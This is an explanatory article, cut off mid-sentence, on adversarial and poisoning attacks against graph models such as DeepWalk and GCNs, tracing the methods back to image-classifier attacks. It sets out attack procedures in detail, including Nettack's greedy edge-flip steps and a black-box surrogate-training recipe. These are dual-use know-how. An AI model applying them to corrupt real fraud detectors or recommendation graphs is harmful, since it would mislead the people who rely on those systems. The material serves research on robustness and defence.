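# Poisoning attacks on node embeddings, and how adversarial methods moved from images to graphs

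## Graphs, node embeddings and the two kinds of attack

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them, such as people linked by friendships, web pages by hyperlinks, or scientific papers by citations. Machine-learning systems use graphs to predict things that nobody has recorded, such as the topic of a paper or a customer's next purchase. Many of these systems first compute a node embedding, a short vector of numbers for each node, with similar vectors for nodes that are close together in the graph. All their later predictions depend on the links, which are often easy to fake. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to data to cause a learned model to fail. The smallest such change to a graph is adding or deleting a single link.

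Researchers first studied these perturbations in image classifiers and began adapting the methods to graphs in 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why this was difficult. A link is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Nodes also depend on one another, so changing one part of the graph affects predictions in other parts. It is also hard to define when a change to a graph would go unnoticed.

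### The graph as a matrix

Take five nodes with the links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, which make a triangle with a tail. The adjacency matrix $A$ of this graph has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 everywhere else:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The links have no direction, so each appears twice in $A$. For example, the link between nodes 3 and 4 appears in row 3, column 4 and in row 4, column 3. The graph's five links therefore produce ten ones in $A$. An edge flip adds a missing link or removes an existing one, which changes two entries of $A$. The attacker's budget is the number of flips available, though some attacks also count changes to node features or labels. Five nodes form ten pairs, so an attacker with a budget of one has ten possible flips on this graph.

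Two prediction tasks recur in the literature. In node classification, some nodes have a class label and the system predicts the labels of the others. In link prediction, the system scores pairs of nodes by how likely a link between them is, as a shop does when it recommends an item to a user. Both tasks rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 are papers on neural networks, node 5 is a paper on learning theory, and node 4 has no label. Node 4 has one neighbour of each class, so a plain vote among its neighbours is tied. Adding a single false citation between nodes 2 and 4 breaks the tie, and node 4 is labelled a neural networks paper.

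### DeepWalk

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) took a method for learning word vectors from sentences and applied it to graphs. The algorithm starts a random walk at every node, and each step moves to a neighbour of the current node, chosen uniformly at random. On the small graph above, a walk from node 5 might run 5, 4, 3, 1, 2. The algorithm treats that sequence as a sentence and its nodes as words.

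It then slides a window along the walk. For each node $v_i$ it adjusts the vector $\Phi(v_i)$ by a small gradient step, so that the vector becomes a better predictor of the nodes up to $w$ places before and after it:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; -\log \Pr\big(\{v_{i-w},\dots,v_{i-1},v_{i+1},\dots,v_{i+w}\} \mid \Phi(v_i)\big)$$

With $w=1$, training on the walk above adjusts the vector of node 3 to better predict nodes 4 and 1. The order of nodes inside the window has no effect. Normalising a probability over all nodes at every step would be too slow on a large network, so the algorithm places the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicts the path to a leaf. The computation per prediction then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of nodes, rather than with the number itself. After many walks, nodes with similar surroundings have similar vectors. Perozzi and colleagues ran 80 walks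 from each node, with a window of 10 and vectors of 128 numbers.

Class labels are used only at the end, when a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) is trained on the vectors of the labelled nodes and then classifies the rest. On BlogCatalog, a network of 10,312 bloggers with 39 topic labels, Perozzi and colleagues compared DeepWalk with spectral clustering, an older method that takes its vectors from the eigenvectors of a matrix of the graph. With labels for 10% of the nodes, DeepWalk reached a micro-F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 36.0%, against 31.1% for spectral clustering. With 90% labelled, spectral clustering was slightly ahead, at 42.6% to 42.0%. DeepWalk is therefore more useful when labels are scarce, which is also when its user has little information besides the links.

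The best flip for attacking DeepWalk is hard to calculate. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* that even a few flips change the set of possible walks, and therefore the whole training corpus. Drawing a random walk is also not differentiable, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient of the vectors' quality with respect to an individual link. Bojchevski and Günnemann get around this by using the fact that DeepWalk is, under certain assumptions, equivalent to factorising a matrix computed from $A$.

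### Graph convolutional networks

The other standard target is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Besides the adjacency matrix it takes a feature matrix $X$ with one row per node; for a scientific paper, the row records which words occur in it. The two-layer version computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\big)\, W^{(1)}\Big)$$

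The innermost product $\hat{A}X$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and those of its neighbours. The learned matrix $W^{(0)}$ then mixes the features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer repeats the weighted sum and applies another learned matrix, $W^{(1)}$. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training adjusts both weight matrices to minimise $-\sum_v \ln Z_{v,c_v}$ over the labelled nodes, where $c_v$ is the known class of $v$.

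The weights in $\hat{A}$ are computed directly from the links. Kipf and Welling first link every node to itself. They then set $\hat{A}_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$ for each linked pair, where $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ (its number of links) plus one for the self-link. In the five-node graph, node 4's weights are 0.33 for itself, 0.29 for node 3 and 0.41 for node 5.

Two layers carry information across at most two links, so the prediction for node 5 depends only on the features of nodes 3, 4 and 5. If an attacker adds the link 1–5, the prediction depends on the features of all five nodes. The new link also raises node 5's degree, which lowers the weight between nodes 4 and 5 from 0.41 to 0.33. This changes the prediction for node 4, even though node 4 is at neither end of the new link. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via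 Meta Learning*, describe this propagation of information as both the core strength of graph convolution and a major weakness, since an attacker can change a node's prediction without altering any of its own attributes or links.

Kipf and Welling's tests show how much a GCN depends on the links. On their version of Cora, a network of citations between papers, the GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. The same kind of neural network without the links, using only the papers' words, classified 55.1% correctly, so about 26 points of the GCN's accuracy depend on data that an attacker might be able to edit. DeepWalk reached 67.2%, but the comparison is not quite even because it uses the links and not the words.

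### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. The two are easy to distinguish for image classifiers, because the attacked image is normally not in the training set.

Node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, with their links and features, and only their labels are missing. Kipf and Welling, for instance, trained with 20 labels per class but with the features of every paper. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) conclude that an attack on the test nodes is also an attack on the training data, and that the usual evasion assumption of a fixed model is unrealistic here. This applies even more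 strongly to DeepWalk, whose vectors are rows in a table learned from one particular graph. Changing a link has no effect on those vectors until someone trains the model again.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a defender can achieve perfect robustness to transductive evasion by memorising the clean graph. If all the test nodes were present in training and the attacker makes the only change since then, the defender can store the clean graph and restore it before every prediction. Accuracy does not fall, but the model has learned nothing about attacks. To demonstrate this in practice, they trained a flexible model partly on labels that an earlier model had predicted from the clean graph. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attack because it had memorised which features went with which predicted label.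 They propose testing on nodes that arrive after training (the inductive setting) instead. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks by evolutionary search, also warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness. Memorisation does not protect against poisoning, because the defender never had the clean graph.

Jin and colleagues write both kinds of attack as one problem. Let $G$ be the clean graph, $\hat G$ the attacker's version, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of graphs that the attacker's budget allows. The model is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$:

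$$\min_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training, which finds the parameters with the lowest training loss on some graph $G'$. The left-hand side is the attacker's search for the graph on which the trained model does worst, as measured by a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ that is low when the model errs. For evasion, $G' = G$, so training happens once, before the search begins. For poisoning, $G' = \hat G$, so each graph the attacker considers has its own trained model. Poisoning is therefore a bi-level problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation.

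For a node embedding no labels are involved, and Bojchevski and Günnemann can use one loss for both sides. With $Z$ now standing for the matrix of all node vectors and $f$ for the number of flips,

$$\max_{\hat A}\; \mathcal{L}(\hat A, Z^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z^* = \arg\min_{Z} \mathcal{L}(\hat A, Z), \qquad \|\hat A - A\|_0 = 2f$$

The attacker chooses a graph that even the best vectors the embedding method can find will fit badly. The last term counts the entries that differ between the two matrices, and each flip changes two entries.

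Trying every possible attack is infeasible on any graph of useful size. A network of 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million pairs, so a budget of two flips already allows nearly eight trillion different attacks, each requiring its own training run. The attacker also can't follow a gradient in small steps, because a link is either present or absent. Most methods in this field avoid one or both of these difficulties.

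Poisoning is harder to compute, but it is less clear whether it also does more damage. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) assumes that it does. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on a fixed model and on one retrained on the altered graph, using sets of 50 target nodes that the clean model had classified correctly. With one change allowed on Cora, Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018) made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets when the model was fixed and 33.5% when it was retrained. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 28.1% and 36.4%. A different attack, PR-BCD, showed no such rise on Citeseer, with 34.5% and 34.3%. Part of the difference may not come from the attack, because the targets were nodes that the first model got right, ten of each 50 by the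 narrowest margins, and a second training run might misclassify a few of those even on a clean graph. The figures do establish that the attacks still work after retraining.

### What an attacker wants and knows

The papers give practical motives for studying these attacks. Bojchevski and Günnemann mention link farms, groups of web pages that exist to link to one another and raise a page's search ranking, and Sybil attacks, in which one person operates many false identities. They add that spammers can easily create fake followers on a social network. Jin and colleagues describe fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to slip past a fraud detector. The experiments, however, rarely use data from such settings. They run mostly on citation networks and similar public graphs, and the simulated attacker can often delete links as freely as add them, whereas a spammer has no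 obvious way to delete a link between two strangers.

A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for one node or a small set of nodes. A global attack (also called untargeted, non-targeted or general) is meant to lower performance across the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks by where the changes are made. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates the target node itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker can only manipulate other nodes. For example, a fraudster might use a few hijacked accounts to change how the model classifies an account he doesn't control.

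Global attacks can use evasion as well as poisoning, though surveys do not always agree on how these categories combine. An attacker can leave the model's parameters unchanged and still alter the links around many test nodes at once. Gosch and colleagues define such an attack, with the error over all test nodes as its objective. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) maintains that global attacks are possible only by poisoning because evasion leaves the parameters unchanged, but that conclusion does not follow.

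The terms for the attacker's knowledge are even less precise. White-box means the attacker knows the graph, the features, the training labels and the parameters of the trained model. Grey-box usually means the attacker has the data and the training labels but not the model. The attacker then trains a surrogate model to stand in for the real one, computes the attack on it, and relies on transferability, the degree to which an attack computed on one model also harms another.

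Black-box has at least three meanings. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can see the graph and its features and can query the model. The survey of trustworthy networks requires only that the parameters be unknown, which makes every poisoning attack black-box, since the model has not yet been trained when the attack takes place. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) allows the attacker only a limited number of queries and no other knowledge of the target system. These differences make attacks harder to compare. In their attack on DeepWalk, Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model, but Jin and colleagues classify the attack as black-box, presumably because it needs neither labels nor trained weights. Readers therefore learn little from the label unless the author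 also says which of the graph, the training labels and the model the attacker has.

### Three datasets and a counting problem

Much of the evidence comes from three small networks. The sizes below are from Zügner and colleagues, who kept only the largest connected part of each network. The average degree follows from these sizes.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Average degree | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
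| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | citations between papers |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | citations between papers |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | links between political blogs |

A graph's average degree matters when interpreting results. Three flips can nearly equal the number of links an average Citeseer paper has, but they equal only about a ninth of the links an average political blog has.

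Results on "Cora" from two papers may concern different graphs. Kipf and Welling's Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 links, and their Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and 4,732 links. Some authors also count each link twice, once for each of its two entries in the adjacency matrix. Bojchevski and Günnemann list 15,962 links for Cora-ML and 33,428 for PolBlogs, exactly double the figures above. They list 7,336 for Citeseer, which halves to 3,668, slightly different from the figure in the table. But they calculate percentages from the single count. They describe 250 flips on Cora-ML as 3.1% of the links, which is correct for 7,981 links.

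Gosch and colleagues, however, equate a 5% change to Cora-ML with 798 changes, which is 5% of the doubled figure. If each change is a whole link, the attacker has altered 10% of the network.

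## What attacks on image classifiers had established by 2017

The attacks on graphs reuse methods that researchers developed for image classifiers between 2013 and 2017. Images are convenient to attack because a classifier receives them as numbers, and the attacker can change any of these slightly. In a greyscale image, each pixel is a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker who knows the model can compute the gradient of its loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

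### The smallest change that alters a prediction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that makes a network give an image a label of the attacker's choice. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixels, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \qquad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

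The condition $f(x+r)=l$ either holds or doesn't, so it has no useful gradient. The attack replaced it with a penalty and minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$, trying different values of $c$ to find a small change $r$ that still produced the label $l$. It used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from its gradients.

The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network. Changes that are hard to see made AlexNet, a photograph classifier, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right.

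### One step along the gradient

Running an optimiser for every image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the correct label. Every pixel moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

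They argued that such a crude step works because neural networks behave much like linear functions. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A linear classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. It predicts "seven" if the score is above zero. For one image the score is 1.00. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative (assume that no pixel is too close to black or white for this). Each pixel shifts the score by only 0.002, but all the shifts have the same sign:

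$$784 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 1.57$$

The score falls to −0.57 and the prediction changes. If the direction for each pixel had been random, most of the shifts would have cancelled, leaving a typical total of 0.002 × √784 = 0.06.

A change of 0.1 is a tenth of the range from black to white. A viewer might notice it as faint speckle but could still read the digit. Invisible attacks need images with more pixels. Digital images usually store 256 brightness levels, and changing each pixel by one level would shift the score in the example by 0.06. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size, changing each value by one level would shift the score by nearly 12.

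Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, so depth was not the cause of the weakness.

Later work challenged the strict form of the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested FGSM directly and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This rules out exact linearity between the two images, but an attacker needs only approximate linearity, and a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had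 measured the score of the target class along the path from an image to its adversarial version, using Carlini and Wagner's own attack, and found a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line.

### Many small steps

If the loss is not quite linear, the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

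$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. When the limit is $\varepsilon$ per pixel, it clips each pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction.

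Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated gradient steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as a standard test. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. The evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and it can't rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradient steps don't reach.

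They also wrote attack and defence as one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack on a given image. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. A single FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. PGD's extra steps matter more against a model trained to resist attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Networks trained only on images with large FGSM changes had no resistance to PGD, so a test with FGSM alone could make a weak defence look strong.

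### Changing few pixels by a lot

FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did the opposite, and their attack is the closest of these to flipping links in a graph. Let $F_j(x)$ be the network's output for class $j$, and $t$ the class that the attacker wants. The saliency map gives pixel $i$ the value

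$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if brightening the pixel raises the target class and lowers the other classes taken together. Otherwise $S_i = 0$. A high value marks a pixel that does both strongly.

Few single pixels both raise the target class and lower the others, so the attack on digits searches over pairs. In one of the paper's examples, brightening one pixel raises the target class at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the target at 0.5 and the others at 6. Each pixel has a value of zero alone, but together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9. The attack sets the best pair to full intensity, recomputes the derivatives and repeats, without reversing earlier choices, until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

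Papernot and colleagues ran this attack 270,000 times on MNIST and reached the chosen label in 97.1% of cases. Successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. They also showed digits to 349 online participants, who named 95.3% of the unaltered ones correctly. The changes were often visible, but participants still named about 90% of the altered digits correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% above that.

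### A better loss for the attacker

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of measuring the size of a change $\delta$. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. An edge-flip budget in a graph attack is an $L_0$ limit, because it caps the number of edges that change.

Their main improvement was to the function that the attack minimises:

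$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The numbers $Z_i$ are the logits, the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the target class has a logit of 2.5 and the highest logit among the other classes is 4.0, then $f = 1.5$. It reaches zero when these two logits are equal. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds all the others by at least $\kappa$.

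Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but it performed worst of the seven losses Carlini and Wagner compared. When a model is confident, softmax is almost flat, so the gradient near the original image is tiny. They measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ there and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial image, which is about half a million times larger. A constant $c$ large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later on, and the search follows whichever direction changes the label fastest. A loss based on logits avoids most of this problem. Carlini and Wagner used one to break defensive distillation on every image they tried, although that defence had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

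Two practical details of Carlini and Wagner's attacks matter for graphs. A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the $L_0$ attack runs the $L_2$ attack, restores and freezes the pixels that contribute least, and repeats until it can restore no more. Pixels take only 256 values, but Carlini and Wagner treated them as continuous and rounded the result. Rounding sometimes made an attack with very small changes fail, but adjusting pixels one level at a time always repaired it.

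### Attacks that carry over to other models

An adversarial image computed for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of images altered by random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, these error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%.

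Such error rates need to be compared with the classifier's error rate on unaltered images. In another of their tests, images altered to fool one linear classifier caused 22.7% errors in a second, which had been trained to keep its weights very small. But the second classifier already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so almost none of the attack's effect had transferred.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often adversarial MNIST images made for one model were also misclassified by another. Among logistic regression models trained on separate subsets of the data, the rate was more than 94%. Among neural networks it was at least 49%. Rates also varied between different kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the images made for logistic regression, while neural networks were the least vulnerable to images made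 for other kinds of model, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source. An attacker therefore can't infer much about one pair of models from a high rate between another pair.

Transfer lets an attacker work without seeing the target model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can only submit images and read the predicted labels. Their procedure trains a surrogate model:

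1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and train the surrogate on the labels that come back.
3. From each image make a new one, by moving every pixel a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's derivative for that label. This doubles the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then attack the surrogate with a method such as FGSM and submit the results to the target.

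The surrogate has to change its prediction in roughly the same places as the target, but it doesn't have to be especially accurate. A commercial network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images made using such a surrogate. With logistic regression as the surrogate and 800 queries, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google.

According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues (2017) found on large models that untargeted attacks transfer easily, but targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong label, rarely produce that label when transferred.

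Researchers have not settled why transfer happens. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation in the same direction harms them all. Consistent with this, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, described the harmful directions as a subspace that different models partly share. Mądry and colleagues objected that this description holds mainly close to the original image, where the loss is nearly linear, and does not account for attacks that use larger changes.

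The way the target was trained also matters, because a surrogate that is too different from the target can make it look more robust than it is. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under seven steps of PGD, its accuracy was 86.0% when the surrogate was an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% when it was a separately trained copy that had also had adversarial training, and 50.0% when the attack used the network itself.

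### Poisoning before graphs

All these attacks leave the trained model unchanged, but a separate line of research altered the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added a mislabeled point to the training set and moved it to where it most increased the classifier's error. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and only the training points on or inside the margin determine the boundary. As long as the set of these points doesn't change, the conditions for the best boundary give equations for how the boundary shifts when the poisoned point moves. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient to increase the error on separate validation data, retraining the classifier along the way.

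Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put this in general form as a bi-level problem, with training as the inner optimisation. When training has a single well-defined optimum $\theta^*$, the gradient of the training loss is zero there. It must remain zero when the attacker moves a poisoned point $x_p$. Differentiating that condition gives

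$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Take a "model" that is only the mean of ten numbers, trained by minimising $\tfrac12\sum_i(\theta-x_i)^2$. Then $H = 10$ and the mixed derivative is −1, so moving one number by 1 moves the mean by 0.1, as it should. Multiplying this derivative by the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to move the poisoned point.

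The formula is hard to apply to a neural network, because a network with a million weights has a matrix $H$ with a trillion entries, and training usually stops before it reaches an exact optimum. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) instead treated training as a fixed number of gradient steps. Each step is differentiable, so they could work backwards from the final weights to the poisoned data, recovering the earlier weights by running the steps in reverse. They reported little success against deep networks. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* also cites their work as evidence that poisoning transfers between models. By the end of 2017, it was still difficult to corrupt a deep network through a few training points, although fooling a trained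 one was easy.

### Four assumptions that graphs break

Image attacks assume that inputs vary continuously. An attacker who may make a change $\delta$ may also make $s\delta$ for any $s$ between 0 and 1. Pixels satisfy this almost exactly, since rounding to one of 256 levels moves a value by at most 1/510 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an unweighted link, only $s=0$ and $s=1$ are possible. If a gradient method gives a missing link a weight of 0.3, rounding down removes the change and rounding up more than triples it. The gradient may still rank the links usefully. On images, the saliency-map attack chose pixels by their derivatives and set them directly to full intensity, and it usually worked.

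They also assume that examples are independent, meaning that a change to one input affects the model's output for that input only. In Mądry and colleagues' formula the maximum therefore stands inside the average, and each image has its own $\delta$ and its own budget. On a graph, one flip can help the attacker with some nodes and hurt him with others, so a global attack has to choose one altered matrix for all of them together:

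$$\max_{\hat A}\; \sum_v L_v(\hat A)$$

Attacks on image classifiers assume that every image within a chosen distance of the original still shows the same thing to a human viewer. No distance measure guarantees this. Carlini and Wagner left the search for a better one to future work, and Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a limit above 0.5 per pixel allows an attacker to turn any image a uniform grey. But anyone can look at the altered images, or ask other people to, and notice that a limit is too generous. Changes to a graph can be measured by counting the links added or removed, but nobody can look at a citation network of 2,810 papers and see whether three extra links have changed what one of the papers is about.

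The last assumption is that the model's weights $\theta$ do not depend on the attacker's change $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner state this assumption, and it holds even in adversarial training, where the inner attack is computed against the current weights. Poisoning research before 2018 had already dropped it, but that research used continuous features and mostly models simple enough to have a single optimum. An attacker poisoning DeepWalk has to change discrete edges, and DeepWalk's training objective does not have a single optimum.

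## The first attacks on graph classifiers, 2018

Two groups presented attacks on graph neural networks in the summer of 2018. Zügner and colleagues built Nettack, a poisoning attack, while *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied evasion. A link can only be added or removed, not changed slightly, so both groups needed a way to choose which links to flip. Nettack simplifies the model enough to calculate the effect of each flip exactly. Dai and colleagues trained a second neural network to pick the flips.

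### A GCN without its nonlinearity

Solving the poisoning problem exactly would mean training a new GCN for every altered graph. A paper in Cora-ML forms 2,809 pairs with the other papers, so choosing even one flip at that paper would take 2,809 training runs. Zügner and colleagues avoid this with a surrogate model. They remove the ReLU from the two-layer GCN, which leaves

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\hat A\,X\,W^{(0)}W^{(1)}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big)$$

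Here $\hat A$ is the GCN's matrix of link weights. With no ReLU between them, the two learned matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$. This leaves a linear classifier applied to features that the model has averaged twice over the graph.

They train this surrogate once, on the clean graph, and then keep $W$ fixed. The product $XW$ becomes a constant table with one row per node and one column per class, holding the score that each node's own words give to each class. The links affect only $\hat A^2$. For a target $v_0$ with class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker tries to maximise

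$$\mathcal L_s = \max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c} - \big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}$$

This is a difference of logits, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack on images. When it rises above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Fixing $W$ removes the inner half of the bi-level problem, since the attacker no longer has to work out how training would respond to each flip. The attacker therefore computes the attack as if it were evasion, then uses it for poisoning. Zügner and colleagues test whether this works by training real models on the altered graphs.

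### Trying every change

The five-node graph from earlier, with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, is small enough to try all ten flips by hand. Suppose the target is node 4, a paper on learning theory, and a positive score means "neural networks". The words of nodes 1, 2 and 3 score +1 each, those of node 5 score −1, and those of node 4 score −0.5. On the clean graph, the surrogate correctly gives node 4 a negative score, −0.19, which the attacker wants to make positive.

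| Flip | New score of node 4 |
|---|---|
| remove 4–5 | +0.28 |
| add 1–4 or 2–4 | +0.10 |
| add 1–5 or 2–5 | +0.05 |
| add 3–5 | −0.08 |
| remove 1–2 | −0.15 |
| remove 1–3 or 2–3 | −0.20 |
| remove 3–4 | −0.75 |

The best flip cuts node 4 off from the only other paper on its subject. Nettack makes this kind of comparison at every step:

1. List the allowed edge flips and feature changes. Nettack leaves out any that would noticeably disturb the graph's degree distribution or combine words that rarely occur together.
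2. Compute the exact value of $\mathcal L_s$ after each of them.
3. Make the change with the highest value.
4. Repeat from step 1 on the altered graph until the budget runs out.

The victim then trains its own model on the final graph.

This greedy search never reverses a choice or looks two flips ahead, so it evaluates far fewer options than an exhaustive search. With a budget of seven flips, a direct search on one Cora-ML paper evaluates about 20,000 edge flips, while there are more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of seven.

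Each evaluation also has to be fast, and recomputing $\hat A^2$ for every candidate would not be. Two facts help. The target's prediction uses only its own row of $\hat A^2$, and that row is zero except for nodes at most two links away. An entry in the row is a sum over paths of two steps:

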